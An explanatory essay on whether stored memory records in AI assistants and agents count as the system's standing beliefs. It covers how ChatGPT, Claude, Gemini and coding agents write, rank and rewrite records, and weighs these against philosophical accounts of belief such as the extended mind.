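# Persistent memory in AI assistants and agents: are the stored records beliefs of the system?

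## What a standing belief is, and why a stored sentence might be one

Persistent memory is the part of an AI assistant that carries information from one conversation into later ones, often as plain sentences that the software saves and later adds to the assistant's input. Suppose that in March a user mentions being vegetarian, and the software saves the line "The user is vegetarian". In April the user asks only about tax forms. In June the user asks where to eat on Friday, and the assistant suggests a place with a good meatless menu without having to ask about the user's diet. Did the assistant believe in April that the user was vegetarian?

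We would readily say that a human friend still had the belief in April, even while not thinking about anyone's diet, because people don't lose their beliefs whenever their attention moves on. The assistant is a harder case because in April there was only a sentence stored on a disk and a model that had not changed since before March. Whether these amount to a belief depends partly on how the machinery works and partly on what a belief is.

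A language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, points out that people now use the term both for this network and for the larger systems around it, such as ChatGPT, and insists on keeping the two apart. The distinction matters here because the saved sentence belongs to the larger system. The network consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any text. A conversation does not change the weights, but it does fill the context window, which is the text the model can take into account while producing a given reply. This text consists of the user's latest message, the exchange so far, and anything else the software adds.

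A session is one conversation or one run of a task, and when it ends the model retains nothing new. Agents are models that work through long tasks in many steps. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, engineers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote of agents that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Any information carried from a session in March to one in June must therefore be kept outside the model's weights and supplied again through the context window. A record is one item of text that the system keeps between sessions, and the memory store is the whole collection a system can draw on. Products differ in how they write and select records. The terms "record" and "memory store" leave open whether the system believes what is stored.

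### Standing and occurrent belief

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true, without the suggestion of faith or doubt that the word often carries in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives mundane examples, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person has a vast number of such beliefs and can attend to only a few at once. An occurrent belief is one that is active in thought at the moment. A standing belief, which many writers call dispositional, is one that a person holds while not thinking about it, ready to guide thought and action. In the encyclopedia entry, Harry believes that plaid ties are hideous even though the thought seldom crosses his mind, much as Corina can be a runner of six-minute miles while she is asleep. But that description is true of Corina only if there are conditions under which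 she would really run one. Calling a belief "standing" likewise commits the speaker to a claim about what would happen if the occasion came up.

People hold some beliefs that they have never stored. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, call a belief tacit when its content follows easily from things the person already believes. Their example is that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States, which hardly anyone has considered but anyone would agree with at once. Similarly, an assistant's memory store with the line "The user is vegetarian" probably has no line about steakhouses. If the record is a standing belief, the belief that a steakhouse would be a poor choice is at best tacit, and it is tacit only if the system would readily draw that conclusion.

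On a common picture of memory, which the encyclopedia entry likens to a warehouse, a person has a standing belief when a representation of the fact is stored in memory, and the belief becomes occurrent when that representation is retrieved for use in reasoning or planning. The assistant's record fits this picture neatly, since it was in the store in April and entered the context window in June. But the picture presupposes that the store belongs to the mind in question, which is in doubt for the assistant.

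A rough proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers sharpens the doubt. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) says that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations, the temporary numerical values it computes while processing an input, and dispositional attitudes in its weights. The April record is in neither place. The network was processing tax forms, if anything, and its weights were the same as before the user mentioned food. In June, with the record in the context window, the activations may well have encoded the user's diet. If language models have occurrent beliefs at all, there could have been one then, but the standing belief has no obvious place in the activations or the weights.

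### What makes a state a belief

One family of accounts identifies belief with dispositions. To believe that it will rain is to be disposed to act as though it will, to agree when someone says so, and to be surprised by a clear sky. What happens inside the believer matters less. The old difficulty is that these dispositions depend on other mental states. A person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, so most present-day defenders include other mental states when they describe the dispositions. To decide whether the assistant has a belief, a dispositionalist would consider what it would have done if the user had asked about restaurants in April.

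Representationalists hold that a belief is a representation in the mind that has the right content and plays the right causal role, which means it tends to be used in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what one wants. The encyclopedia entry illustrates this with an imaginary robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that water is H2O and fetches it when somebody asks what water is made of. To have the belief, the robot must be disposed to fetch the sentence on the right occasions, not merely contain it. An assistant with a memory store is much like this robot, except that its sentence is in English and sits outside the network that reads it.

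Interpretationists hold that a creature has a belief if an observer can predict its behaviour well by attributing that belief to it, along with suitable desires and a degree of rationality. When Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions, the belief that a hurricane may be coming makes sense of all these actions. According to Daniel Dennett, one of the best-known interpretationists, having that belief is nothing more than showing this pattern of behaviour.

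Not everyone accepts that a system has beliefs just because attributing them predicts its behavior. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, imagines a robot that behaves just like a person because Martian scientists control its limbs and voice remotely. Attributing beliefs and desires to the robot would predict its movements well, but those beliefs and desires would not be the robot's own.

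*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) measures this kind of predictive success. The study used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players in the deduction game Werewolf who might be the werewolf, and social science experiments with results to forecast. Models answered 16 questions about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single degree of belief per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, while weaker models did much worse. This is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what capable models do with a case in front of them. But the facts of the case were always in the prompt, and nothing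 had to persist between sessions, so the result hardly bears at all on whether a stored record is a belief before it is retrieved.

Many philosophers who hold either of the last two views are also functionalists, who think a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects. Evidence produces a belief, which then combines with desires to produce action and is treated as settled in reasoning. On this view it doesn't matter what the state is made of, so even text in a file could be a belief if it had these causes and effects.

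### Losing one belief at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that neural networks and beliefs might be incompatible. They began with the assumptions in everyday talk about the mind that people gain and lose beliefs separately, that beliefs have meaning, and that individual beliefs cause other beliefs and behaviour. They called these assumptions propositional modularity.

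Their first example is Henry, who wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. People readily understand this. The example does not require beliefs to exist in isolation, since nobody could have the belief about the keys without knowing something about cars and refrigerators. When Henry first learned where the keys were, he may or may not have also concluded that they were not in his jacket. He could even have the belief for a long time and keep searching the bedroom for the keys.

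Alice went to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it there. She also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be in. Either pair of belief and desire would have been enough to make her go. People ordinarily accept that only one pair may have moved her while the other played no part, and they assume there is a fact about which one it was. They make the same assumption about reasoning. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. People assume there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

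Ramsey and colleagues contrast this with a family of neural networks in which information is spread widely over the weights, and the hidden units, which lie between input and output, do not represent anything a person could name. Researchers offer these networks as models of thinking itself, on a level with other psychological theories. Ramsey and colleagues trained one example, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and a single output. They used sixteen statements, ten true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"), and trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the correct output for "Cats have legs", which was not among the sixteen. They then trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but none of the differences was the new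 belief. Because every weight helps to encode many statements, Clouseau's question has no clear meaning for these networks. One cannot sensibly ask whether the network's information about fur, for example, played a part in a given answer while its information about paws did not.

They concluded from this that if networks of this family turn out to be the best account of human belief and memory, then there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning releases. They took no position on whether the networks would succeed, and said that a reader who finds the conclusion absurd may treat the argument as a case against the networks.

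They rejected two obvious replies. The first is that the belief is the pattern of activation the network produces when it is given the statement. That pattern is gone with the next input, whereas a standing belief, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, can last for years without being used. The second is that the belief is the lasting disposition to produce that pattern. Dispositions do endure, but the one concerning the train is inseparable from the one concerning the hotel, so neither can be active without the other. They did concede that a hidden, separable code might exist inside the network, and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument.

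In reply, Egan grants that everyday psychology assumes something like modularity, though she notes that nobody strictly loses one belief at a time, since a man who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. But she denies that common sense implies anything about how a brain or a network realises a belief. Six-year-olds attribute beliefs competently without knowing anything about cognitive architecture. The gene for sickle cell anaemia has a distinct effect on the body, and geneticists rightly say that it causes the condition, even if its chemical structure is not a natural unit in biochemistry. Beliefs might similarly be distinct at their own level but spread out at the level below. Egan seems to have the better argument, and if she is right, the weights of a language model could hold standing beliefs after all. However, they could not hold one about this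 user's diet, which the model learned of only after training.

### A list of sentences beside the network

A memory store supplies what Network A lacked. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes external memory as separating the computation, which happens in the model's parameters, from the knowledge, which sits outside them. In one variety, the long-term memory is a set of text documents. Each record is a distinct item whose meaning any reader of English can make out. One can delete a line and leave the others as they were, just as Henry lost one belief during his nap and kept the rest. Ramsey and colleagues discussed a similar example that critics had put to them, in which sentences stored by a word processor can be erased one at a time even when the computer scatters their parts across its memory. In 1990 that example was an analogy for the hidden structure a network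 might have, but stored text is now a working part of the system.

The arrangement also resembles an older kind of psychological model that they described as comfortably compatible with modularity. In those models, beliefs are strings of symbols, and a belief becomes active when it moves from long-term memory into the smaller memory of a central processor. Here a neural network, the language model, fills the processor's role. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), external memory lets the model work from a selected slice of the relevant history instead of having to recover that history from its parameters.

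So Clouseau's question makes sense again. The record may have led to the meatless menu in June, or the restaurant may just have been the nearest one, and someone could find out by deleting the record and asking again. Experiments can therefore test the causal part of modularity, and also informational integration, the tendency of a change in one belief to produce fitting changes in related ones.

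Being a distinct, meaningful sentence that affects behavior does little to make a record a belief. If Egan is right, beliefs don't need to be stored separately, so separate storage is little reason to call a record a belief. A note on a refrigerator door saying there is no milk has all these features, but nobody thinks the refrigerator believes it. To be a belief, the sentence must also be connected to a believer in some way.

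### Otto's notebook

The best-known proposal about what the tie could be comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She plainly believed this before she consulted her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down what he learns and looks up what he needs. He looks up the museum's address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that the notebook entry was his standing belief even though it was outside his body.

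Clark and Chalmers reject the natural objection that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed the belief about the museum on reading it. They say this takes "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory, and Otto uses his notebook so constantly and automatically that mentioning it whenever we explain his actions would complicate the explanation without improving it. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical from the skin inward, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and only the difference between the notebooks explains why the two men go to different places.

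Several differences between Otto and Inga are shallow. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto cannot read the notebook in the dark or in the shower, but Inga keeps her belief even while she is asleep and cannot recall the address. Her memory has a faster link to the rest of her mind, yet a woman with an unusually slow link would still believe what she could recall. Clark and Chalmers say it begs the question to object that Otto has to perceive the entry whereas Inga just remembers, because the objection assumes that the notebook is outside the system that does the believing. It would count against Otto if the notebook were often missing when he needed it.

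Clark and Chalmers acknowledge that people may not ordinarily use the word "belief" this broadly. They argue that it should cover Otto's case because the broader notion explains more. Their thesis is therefore partly a proposal about what the concept should cover, and anyone who applies the thesis to machines also accepts that proposal.

Not every scrap of writing qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

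1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
2. Its information is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. On retrieving the information he automatically endorses it.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Endorsing an entry here means taking it to be true, not just reading it. A person can read a whole horoscope without endorsing any of it, but Otto takes the entries in his notebook to be true.

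Clark and Chalmers write that the first three features certainly play a crucial role. They call the fourth arguable, since a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having consciously endorsed them. In a footnote they add that one could drop the fourth and also read the first as being only about what Otto is now disposed to do, so that a belief's history would no longer matter. This choice matters a great deal for any sentence that entered a store without somebody's considered assent. Researchers who build memory for language agents have begun to borrow the conditions. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) lists the first three as the criteria and mentions the fourth as one that Clark and Chalmers suggest only tentatively.

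The conditions can be met to different degrees. Someone who rarely acts without checking a Filofax is much like Otto, while someone who often answers "I don't know" when the answer is in the Filofax is less like him. For cases in between, Clark and Chalmers accept that there may be no fact of the matter, or that the answer may depend on the standards being applied. They also ask whether Otto believes an entry that someone else has slipped into his notebook, but they don't answer the question.

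## How records are written, stored and put before the model

Otto wrote the entries in his notebook and looked them up himself. In an AI assistant, several parts do those jobs. A model usually writes the record, a database or a folder of files holds it, and either the model or the surrounding software determines when to fetch it. Companies divide the work differently, and some have changed their approach more than once since 2024. So the fact about the user's diet may be stored in a list, in a paragraph that the system keeps rewriting, or only in the transcript of the March conversation.

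### From the remark to the record

Suppose the user's remark in March was "I don't eat meat, so what can I do with these lentils?" The first version of ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, might not have recorded this, because the user mentions the diet only in passing. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of how the feature has changed, explains that ChatGPT wrote "saved memories" only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore.

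If the cue was strong enough, ChatGPT added an item to a list. The list was separate from the chat history, and OpenAI told users at the time, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, that deleting a chat did not erase the memories made from it. This design best fits the picture of a sentence that is stored and later retrieved.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming, which goes through a user's past chats and selects what to keep without being asked. At first this only supplemented the list. In June 2026 the company began rolling out a new design built on dreaming. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026, the older system keeps an explicit list of items, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary of the user. Some users can switch between the two. Under the newer design, the lentil remark could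 become a record after the conversation had ended.

Users can open a page that shows the summary. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes it as grouped under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI warns that the page is a high-level view and may omit details that memory can still use. The user's diet might therefore affect the menu in June without appearing on the page, so the page is a less reliable guide to what the system has stored than the old list was to its own contents. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, saved memories, files in the user's library, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions (standing directions that the user writes), so one fact about a diet could easily appear in four of these places.

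Claude's memory changed from a summary to something like a list in the same year that the other company's product changed from a list to a summary. Claude's older design, which some business customers still have, combined a user's chats into a single synthesis every 24 hours and supplied it to each new conversation outside a project. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves individual topics during the conversation, either unprompted or because the user says "remember this". Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these topics as short files that the user can open and change. Anyone who thinks beliefs must be stored separately should therefore give different verdicts on the two products, and would have given the opposite verdicts about a year earlier.

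Whether Claude would save the lentil remark may depend on why the user avoids meat. By default, Claude does not store information about sensitive subjects, including health and religious beliefs. Diet itself is not on the list, but Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of something users must opt in to storing. Claude would presumably save the remark if the user just dislikes meat, but might show a notice about the setting instead if the user gave up meat on a cardiologist's advice.

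Google's assistant, Gemini, draws on more than conversation. Google lets users connect it to Workspace (which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive), Photos, YouTube, and services such as Search and Maps. Gemini can therefore pick up facts, and falsehoods, about someone who never told it anything. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's description of the system, gives the example of a receipt for heavy metal tickets bought as a birthday present for a brother, from which the model may wrongly conclude that the user likes heavy metal. In November 2026 Google began rolling out a page called Memory summary. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that the page sorts what Gemini remembers into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and that users can edit it and see a history of changes.

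A model interprets what a user says before recording it, so the record is often not in the user's own words. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, describes asking Gemini in Afrikaans to remember that Ellis had two cats. The summary recorded this in English. Rewording can also change the meaning. Recording "I don't eat meat" as "The user is vegetarian" requires a small inference, which would be wrong for a user who eats fish.

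### From the record to the reply

In June the user asks, "Where should I eat on Friday?" The software puts together the text that the model will read, which typically includes the company's instructions, any custom instructions, some stored material about the user, and the question. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* states that the system may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, as it does with custom instructions. The line about the user's diet is now part of the input. The model processes it with the same weights it uses for everyone else, and could have given much the same answer if the user had typed "I'm vegetarian" before the question.

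*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, makes the same point about agents, which can adapt to a user or a codebase over time "without retraining or weight updates". The March remark could still end up in the training data of a later model. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a certain setting on, and Google trains on prompts and responses in Gemini and on the summaries and inferences used in answering. But this is a separate, slow route. The saved record works the day after it is written, with the old weights, whether or not any training happens.

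Some systems put all their stored text in front of the model every time, as Claude's older design did with its daily synthesis. This stops working when the text no longer fits in the model's context window. Venkatachary notes that Gemini 3 has a context window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and that a user's emails and photos alone are often many times larger. Google addresses this with "context packing", which finds the pieces that matter for a request and combines them into what the model reads.

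Other systems first decide whether to search their stored records. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when relevant context is likely to improve the answer. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini similarly determines whether past chats, custom instructions or connected apps could help. When Claude searches past chats, the search appears in the conversation as a tool call, a request the model sends to another program, which returns text. The method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches stored text that seems relevant and adds it to the input before the model writes its reply.

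Searching old material can make a record unnecessary. Venkatachary describes a user who asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for the trip and checks past restaurant reservations to see what the user likes. If every reservation were at a vegetarian restaurant, the model might infer that the user is vegetarian, even though nobody had written that down. This is closer to drawing a conclusion than to remembering one, and a system that worked only this way would have no stored sentence to call a belief.

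A record can also affect a response before the model starts writing it. ChatGPT may use stored dietary preferences to word a web search for restaurants, so the results might not include steakhouses. The user may then see a list of sources under the reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an older help page, says that Gemini's label for saved information sometimes appears by mistake. Deleting a record and asking again therefore gives stronger evidence of whether it affected the response than the list or label does.

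### Ranking records by recency, importance and relevance

The companies' accounts leave out the exact rule by which their products choose what to fetch. Researchers have published rules of their own, and the best known comes from Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*. They built a small simulated town in which each of 25 characters was run by a language model. Each character had a growing list of records in plain English, with the time of writing and the time of last retrieval. When a character had to act, the software scored every record for three things:

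- **Recency** starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the record was last retrieved.
- **Importance** is a number from 1 to 10, which a language model assigns to the record when it is written. Brushing one's teeth is near 1 and a break-up near 10.
- **Relevance** measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers (an embedding), and the software computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is higher for texts about similar things.

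The software then rescales each of the three so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them up:

score = (a × recency) + (b × importance) + (c × relevance)

Park and colleagues set the weights a, b and c all to 1. The highest-scoring records that fit go into the context window.

Here is how it would work for the question about Friday, with invented ratings. The store holds three records. The system last retrieved the one about diet 90 days ago, the one about taxes 50 days ago, and the one about a cinema booking yesterday. Each cell gives the raw value and then the rescaled one.

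| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The user is vegetarian" | 0.00002 → 0.00 | 7 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 1.00 | 2.00 |
| "The user is preparing a tax return" | 0.002 → 0.00 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.10 → 0.00 | 0.50 |
| "The user has cinema tickets for Friday at eight" | 0.887 → 1.00 | 3 → 0.00 | 0.40 → 0.75 | 1.75 |

The diet record ranks first by a small margin. If the model that rated the records in March had given it a 4 instead of a 7, its rescaled importance would drop to 0.50 and its score to 1.50. The tax record would rise to 1.00, and the cinema tickets, still at 1.75, would rank first. If there were room for only one record, the model would receive the film's start time and not the fact that the user avoids meat. The stored sentence about the diet would be the same, but how readily it can guide the answer depends on a rating made three months earlier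 and on the other records in the store.

Retrieving the diet record also resets its recency, so a user who asks about restaurants every week keeps it fresh, while one who asks only about taxes lets it fade. At this decay rate, a record loses over half its recency score in a week if it is not retrieved. That may suit a simulation that covers a few days, but over months, any record the system has not used lately has a recency score near zero, so its retrieval depends almost entirely on importance and relevance.

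Later products have kept parts of this scheme and dropped others. Gemini combines dense retrieval (search by embeddings, which roughly corresponds to the relevance term) with searches that the model decides to run through tool calls. In these searches the model can choose its own search terms and try again if the results are poor, whereas the characters in the simulated town got whatever the formula ranked highest. Coding agents often don't rank the notes they read at the start of a session.

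### Notes files

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads two kinds of text notes at the start of each session. According to Anthropic's documentation, CLAUDE.md files contain instructions the user writes, while "auto memory" contains notes Claude writes for itself based on the user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md, a similar file that isn't tied to one company's agent, so different models may use the same notes.

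*Claude Code Memory*, a programmer's reference notes on the tool, describes how much of each file is loaded at the start of a session. CLAUDE.md is loaded whole, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, the agent's own main file, are loaded. Suppose the agent has recorded that the tests fail unless a local database is running. If the note is on line 30, the model sees it in every session, including sessions about the colour of a button. If it is on line 300, the model doesn't see it, even in a session about the tests, unless something leads the agent to open the rest of the file.

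The files guide the agent only by being read. Anthropic says that Claude treats them as context, not "enforced configuration", and tells users who need to be certain an action is blocked to use a hook, which is ordinary code that runs before the agent uses a tool. For example, a line in CLAUDE.md forbidding changes to a payments folder makes such changes less likely, but a hook can block them.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 software projects. Of the files whose content was classified, 69.9 percent gave implementation details, 67.7 percent described the software's architecture, and 62.3 percent gave commands for building and running it. Security and performance each appeared in only 14.5 percent. The study sorted the contents by topic, so it does not show how many lines are descriptions and how many are instructions.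 Still, a description of a program's architecture consists mostly of claims about the program, which suggests that a good part of a typical notes file is the kind of thing someone could believe.

### Rewriting between sessions

Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for a feature still in research preview, explains that as an agent adds notes over many sessions, its store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries because each write is local. A "dream" is a job that reads the store together with transcripts of past sessions and writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated entries with the latest value. It leaves the original store untouched, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes dreaming as a scheduled process whose changes developers can either review or allow to take effect automatically.

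A store might hold three lines about the same person: "The user is vegetarian", "The user prefers restaurants without meat" and, from May, "The user has started eating fish". A dream might replace all three with "The user eats fish but not meat". The new line is more accurate than any of the old ones, but it is not an edited version of any single one, and there is no good answer to whether any particular old record survived.

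OpenAI's dreaming rewrites records as time passes, even if the user has said nothing new. In OpenAI's example, a record of an upcoming trip to Singapore in July becomes a record that the user went there in July 2026. This is sensible, and people constantly do the same without noticing, but the new record may contain something nobody told the system, and it would be false if the user had cancelled the trip.

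These jobs can add conclusions too. Anthropic says that a dream can surface new insights that no single session would reveal, including recurring mistakes and preferences shared across a team. Park and colleagues built a forerunner in 2023. When the importance ratings of a character's recent records added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day, the software prompted the model to list high-level questions those records could answer. It then retrieved records relevant to each question and stored the model's conclusions as new records, each citing the records it rested on. These citations are useful because without them a guess made by a background process looks exactly like something the user said.

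Ding and colleagues treat writing and retrieving as two stages in a longer cycle that also includes validating, updating, forgetting, auditing and rolling back. In the 435 works they reviewed, researchers paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to governing it or undoing its effects.

### Statements, reports and instructions

Memory stores mix several forms of sentence, and only some of them are candidates for belief. Google's help page offers "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car" as examples of the same feature. OpenAI groups "I'm vegetarian", "I live near San Francisco" and an order not to bring up Stan again under the single heading of preferences. For the question of belief it helps to sort them differently:

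- **Statements about the world**, such as "The test suite needs a local database".
- **Statements about the user**, such as "The user is vegetarian".
- **Reports of what the user thinks**, such as "The user thinks the museum closes at five".
- **Instructions**, such as "Always run the tests before committing".

A belief must be capable of being true or false. A note that the database is needed meets this condition, but the instruction "Always run the tests" does not. An agent that skips the tests has disobeyed the instruction but hasn't made it false, whereas a belief that doesn't match the world is false. An instruction in a notes file is therefore more like an order or a resolution than a belief, even if the agent reads it at the start of every session and acts on it.

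An agent that reads the instruction may well form a belief from it, for instance that the user wants the tests run. That belief is about the user, and it could be false if the line was left over from a previous owner of the project. Some lines contain both an order and a claim, such as "Run the tests with the slow option, because the fast one skips the database." The claim would still be a candidate for a belief if someone deleted the order.

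A stored instruction and a stored statement can lead to different behaviour even when they seem interchangeable. "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "The user is vegetarian" both lead a system to suggest vegetarian recipes. But a man who eats everything might save the instruction because he cooks for a vegetarian wife. If he later asks what to order for himself at an airport, a system that has only the instruction has no particular reason to rule out chicken, while a system with the statement does. Ding and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they ask whether each stored item is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. They also warn that nothing in a language model agent prevents a lesson about how to do something from overwriting a fact.

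Reports of opinion also need care because a process that shortens and merges notes could turn them into statements of fact. "The user thinks the museum closes at five" can be true when the museum closes at six. If the system believes anything here, it believes something about the user, and it could consistently also hold a record with the right closing time. Dropping "The user thinks" would leave the store with a false statement about the museum that nobody had checked.

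## The argument that a written record is a belief, and the main objections

The sentence "The user is vegetarian" can be true or false, so it could express a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, go further and argue that some AI systems believe things by having such sentences in a file. The paper is mainly about whether an AI system can be better or worse off, but its argument about belief doesn't depend on the answer.

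The argument concerns language agents, which developers build by wrapping a language model in software that lets it observe, remember and plan. The main example is the simulated town of Park and colleagues, where a character's list of records is called its memory stream. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the best candidate for such an agent's belief is the state of having a declarative sentence with that content in its memory stream. A printout of the same sentences in a drawer would not be a set of beliefs, because nothing would act on it. In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), the two philosophers make the general point that a stored sentence counts as a belief because of the role the agent's software gives it.

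If a record's role determines what the system believes, reading the system's files may not reveal its beliefs. Suppose a programmer changes the software so that it adds "It is false that" to the front of every record before the model sees it. The file still contains "The user is vegetarian", but the assistant now recommends steakhouses. On this view, the assistant believes that the user eats meat.

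### A Valentine's Day party

The initial written description of one character in the simulated town included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The software passed this goal to the part of the program that makes plans, along with a summary of important events from the memory stream. The character then met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan.

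Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first apply the dispositional account of belief, using the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition: people believe that P if they are inclined to act in ways that would fulfil their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. Suppose a neighbour tells the agent she would like dancing at the party (this detail is invented), the software records it, and the agent arranges for music. The music would help the party succeed if she does want dancing, and would be wasted effort if she doesn't. So the record seems to give the agent the disposition Stalnaker describes. It also affects the agent's later plans and reflections, which matters to dispositionalists who consider thinking as well as outward behaviour.

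Eric Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so on his view a system without experiences could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief don't require consciousness, and that Schwitzgebel gives no argument that adding this requirement explains more. They also concede that psychofunctionalists, who define belief by its role in a scientific theory of human thinking, may not accept language agents as believers.

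Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use three conditions from Jerry Fodor for the representational account. The states must be capable of being true or false, they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. One such generalisation is that someone who wants a thing, and believes that some action will get it, tends to take the action. English sentences easily meet the first condition, and they meet the second because the software ensures that they affect what the agent does. Fodor thought that people think in an inner code structured like a language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that language agents already have such a language of thought, and that it is English. They argue much less for the third condition, and their critics have concentrated on it.

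An interpretationist would ask whether attributing beliefs and desires to the agent makes the best sense of its behaviour. In a shorter version of *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the agent's conduct would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party. This is true, but the conversations reveal the agent's goal more clearly than they reveal any belief. The interpretation would also be the same if the memory stream consisted of unreadable numbers and the agent invited people in just the same way. Interpretationism therefore supports the claim that the agent believes the neighbour wants dancing, but not the claim that it believes this by having the stored sentence. How the agent comes to have its dispositions matters almost as little on the dispositional account, so only the representational account really requires the sentence.

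Commercial assistants also differ considerably from the characters in the simulated town. A character's memory stream affects everything important it does, while an assistant can answer a question about tax forms without any record of the user. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mostly reserve the term "language agent" for systems very similar to those in the town. A coding agent that loads its notes at the start of every session is fairly similar, but a chatbot that occasionally searches old conversations is not.

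### Does it only read its notes?

A more modest description is that the assistant believed nothing about the user's diet in April. It took the user to be vegetarian, if at all, only in June, when the software put the record into the model's input. Until then, it believed at most that its notes contained the answer. Philosophers call the corresponding description of Otto the "Otto two-step", because it has him look up the address before he believes it.

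Clark and Chalmers's reply that this takes "one step too many" also has some force here, at least when the assistant's memory is working properly. Over a few months, the assistant might suggest a restaurant, adapt a recipe, choose words for a web search and plan a birthday dinner. "It believes the user is vegetarian" explains all four actions, while the more modest description requires a separate reading of the record for each one.

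The strength of the reply depends on how the system retrieves its records. Claude's older design supplied a synthesis of past chats to every new conversation outside a project, so mentioning the retrieval would add little to an explanation of what the assistant did. But in a system that ranks records and has room for only a few, the diet record may rank too low to reach the model. If the assistant then recommends a steakhouse, any explanation of the recommendation has to mention the retrieval. Clark and Chalmers could answer that the same is true of Inga. People have to mention her memory when she forgets the address, but not when she walks straight to the museum. That answer seems right as long as the lapses are rare.

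The modest description also changes when it is applied to a machine instead of Otto. Otto can believe, without looking, that the address is in his notebook because he remembers the notebook. The model's weights contain nothing about this user's records, and at most they dispose it to trust whatever text the software presents as memory. Between sessions, then, the assistant has no belief even about the notes, and the description implies that it believed nothing about the user at all. This makes the description stronger in one respect. Clark and Chalmers objected to the extra belief about the notebook, but the assistant's answer can be explained without one, by the text in the input and the trained habit of trusting it.

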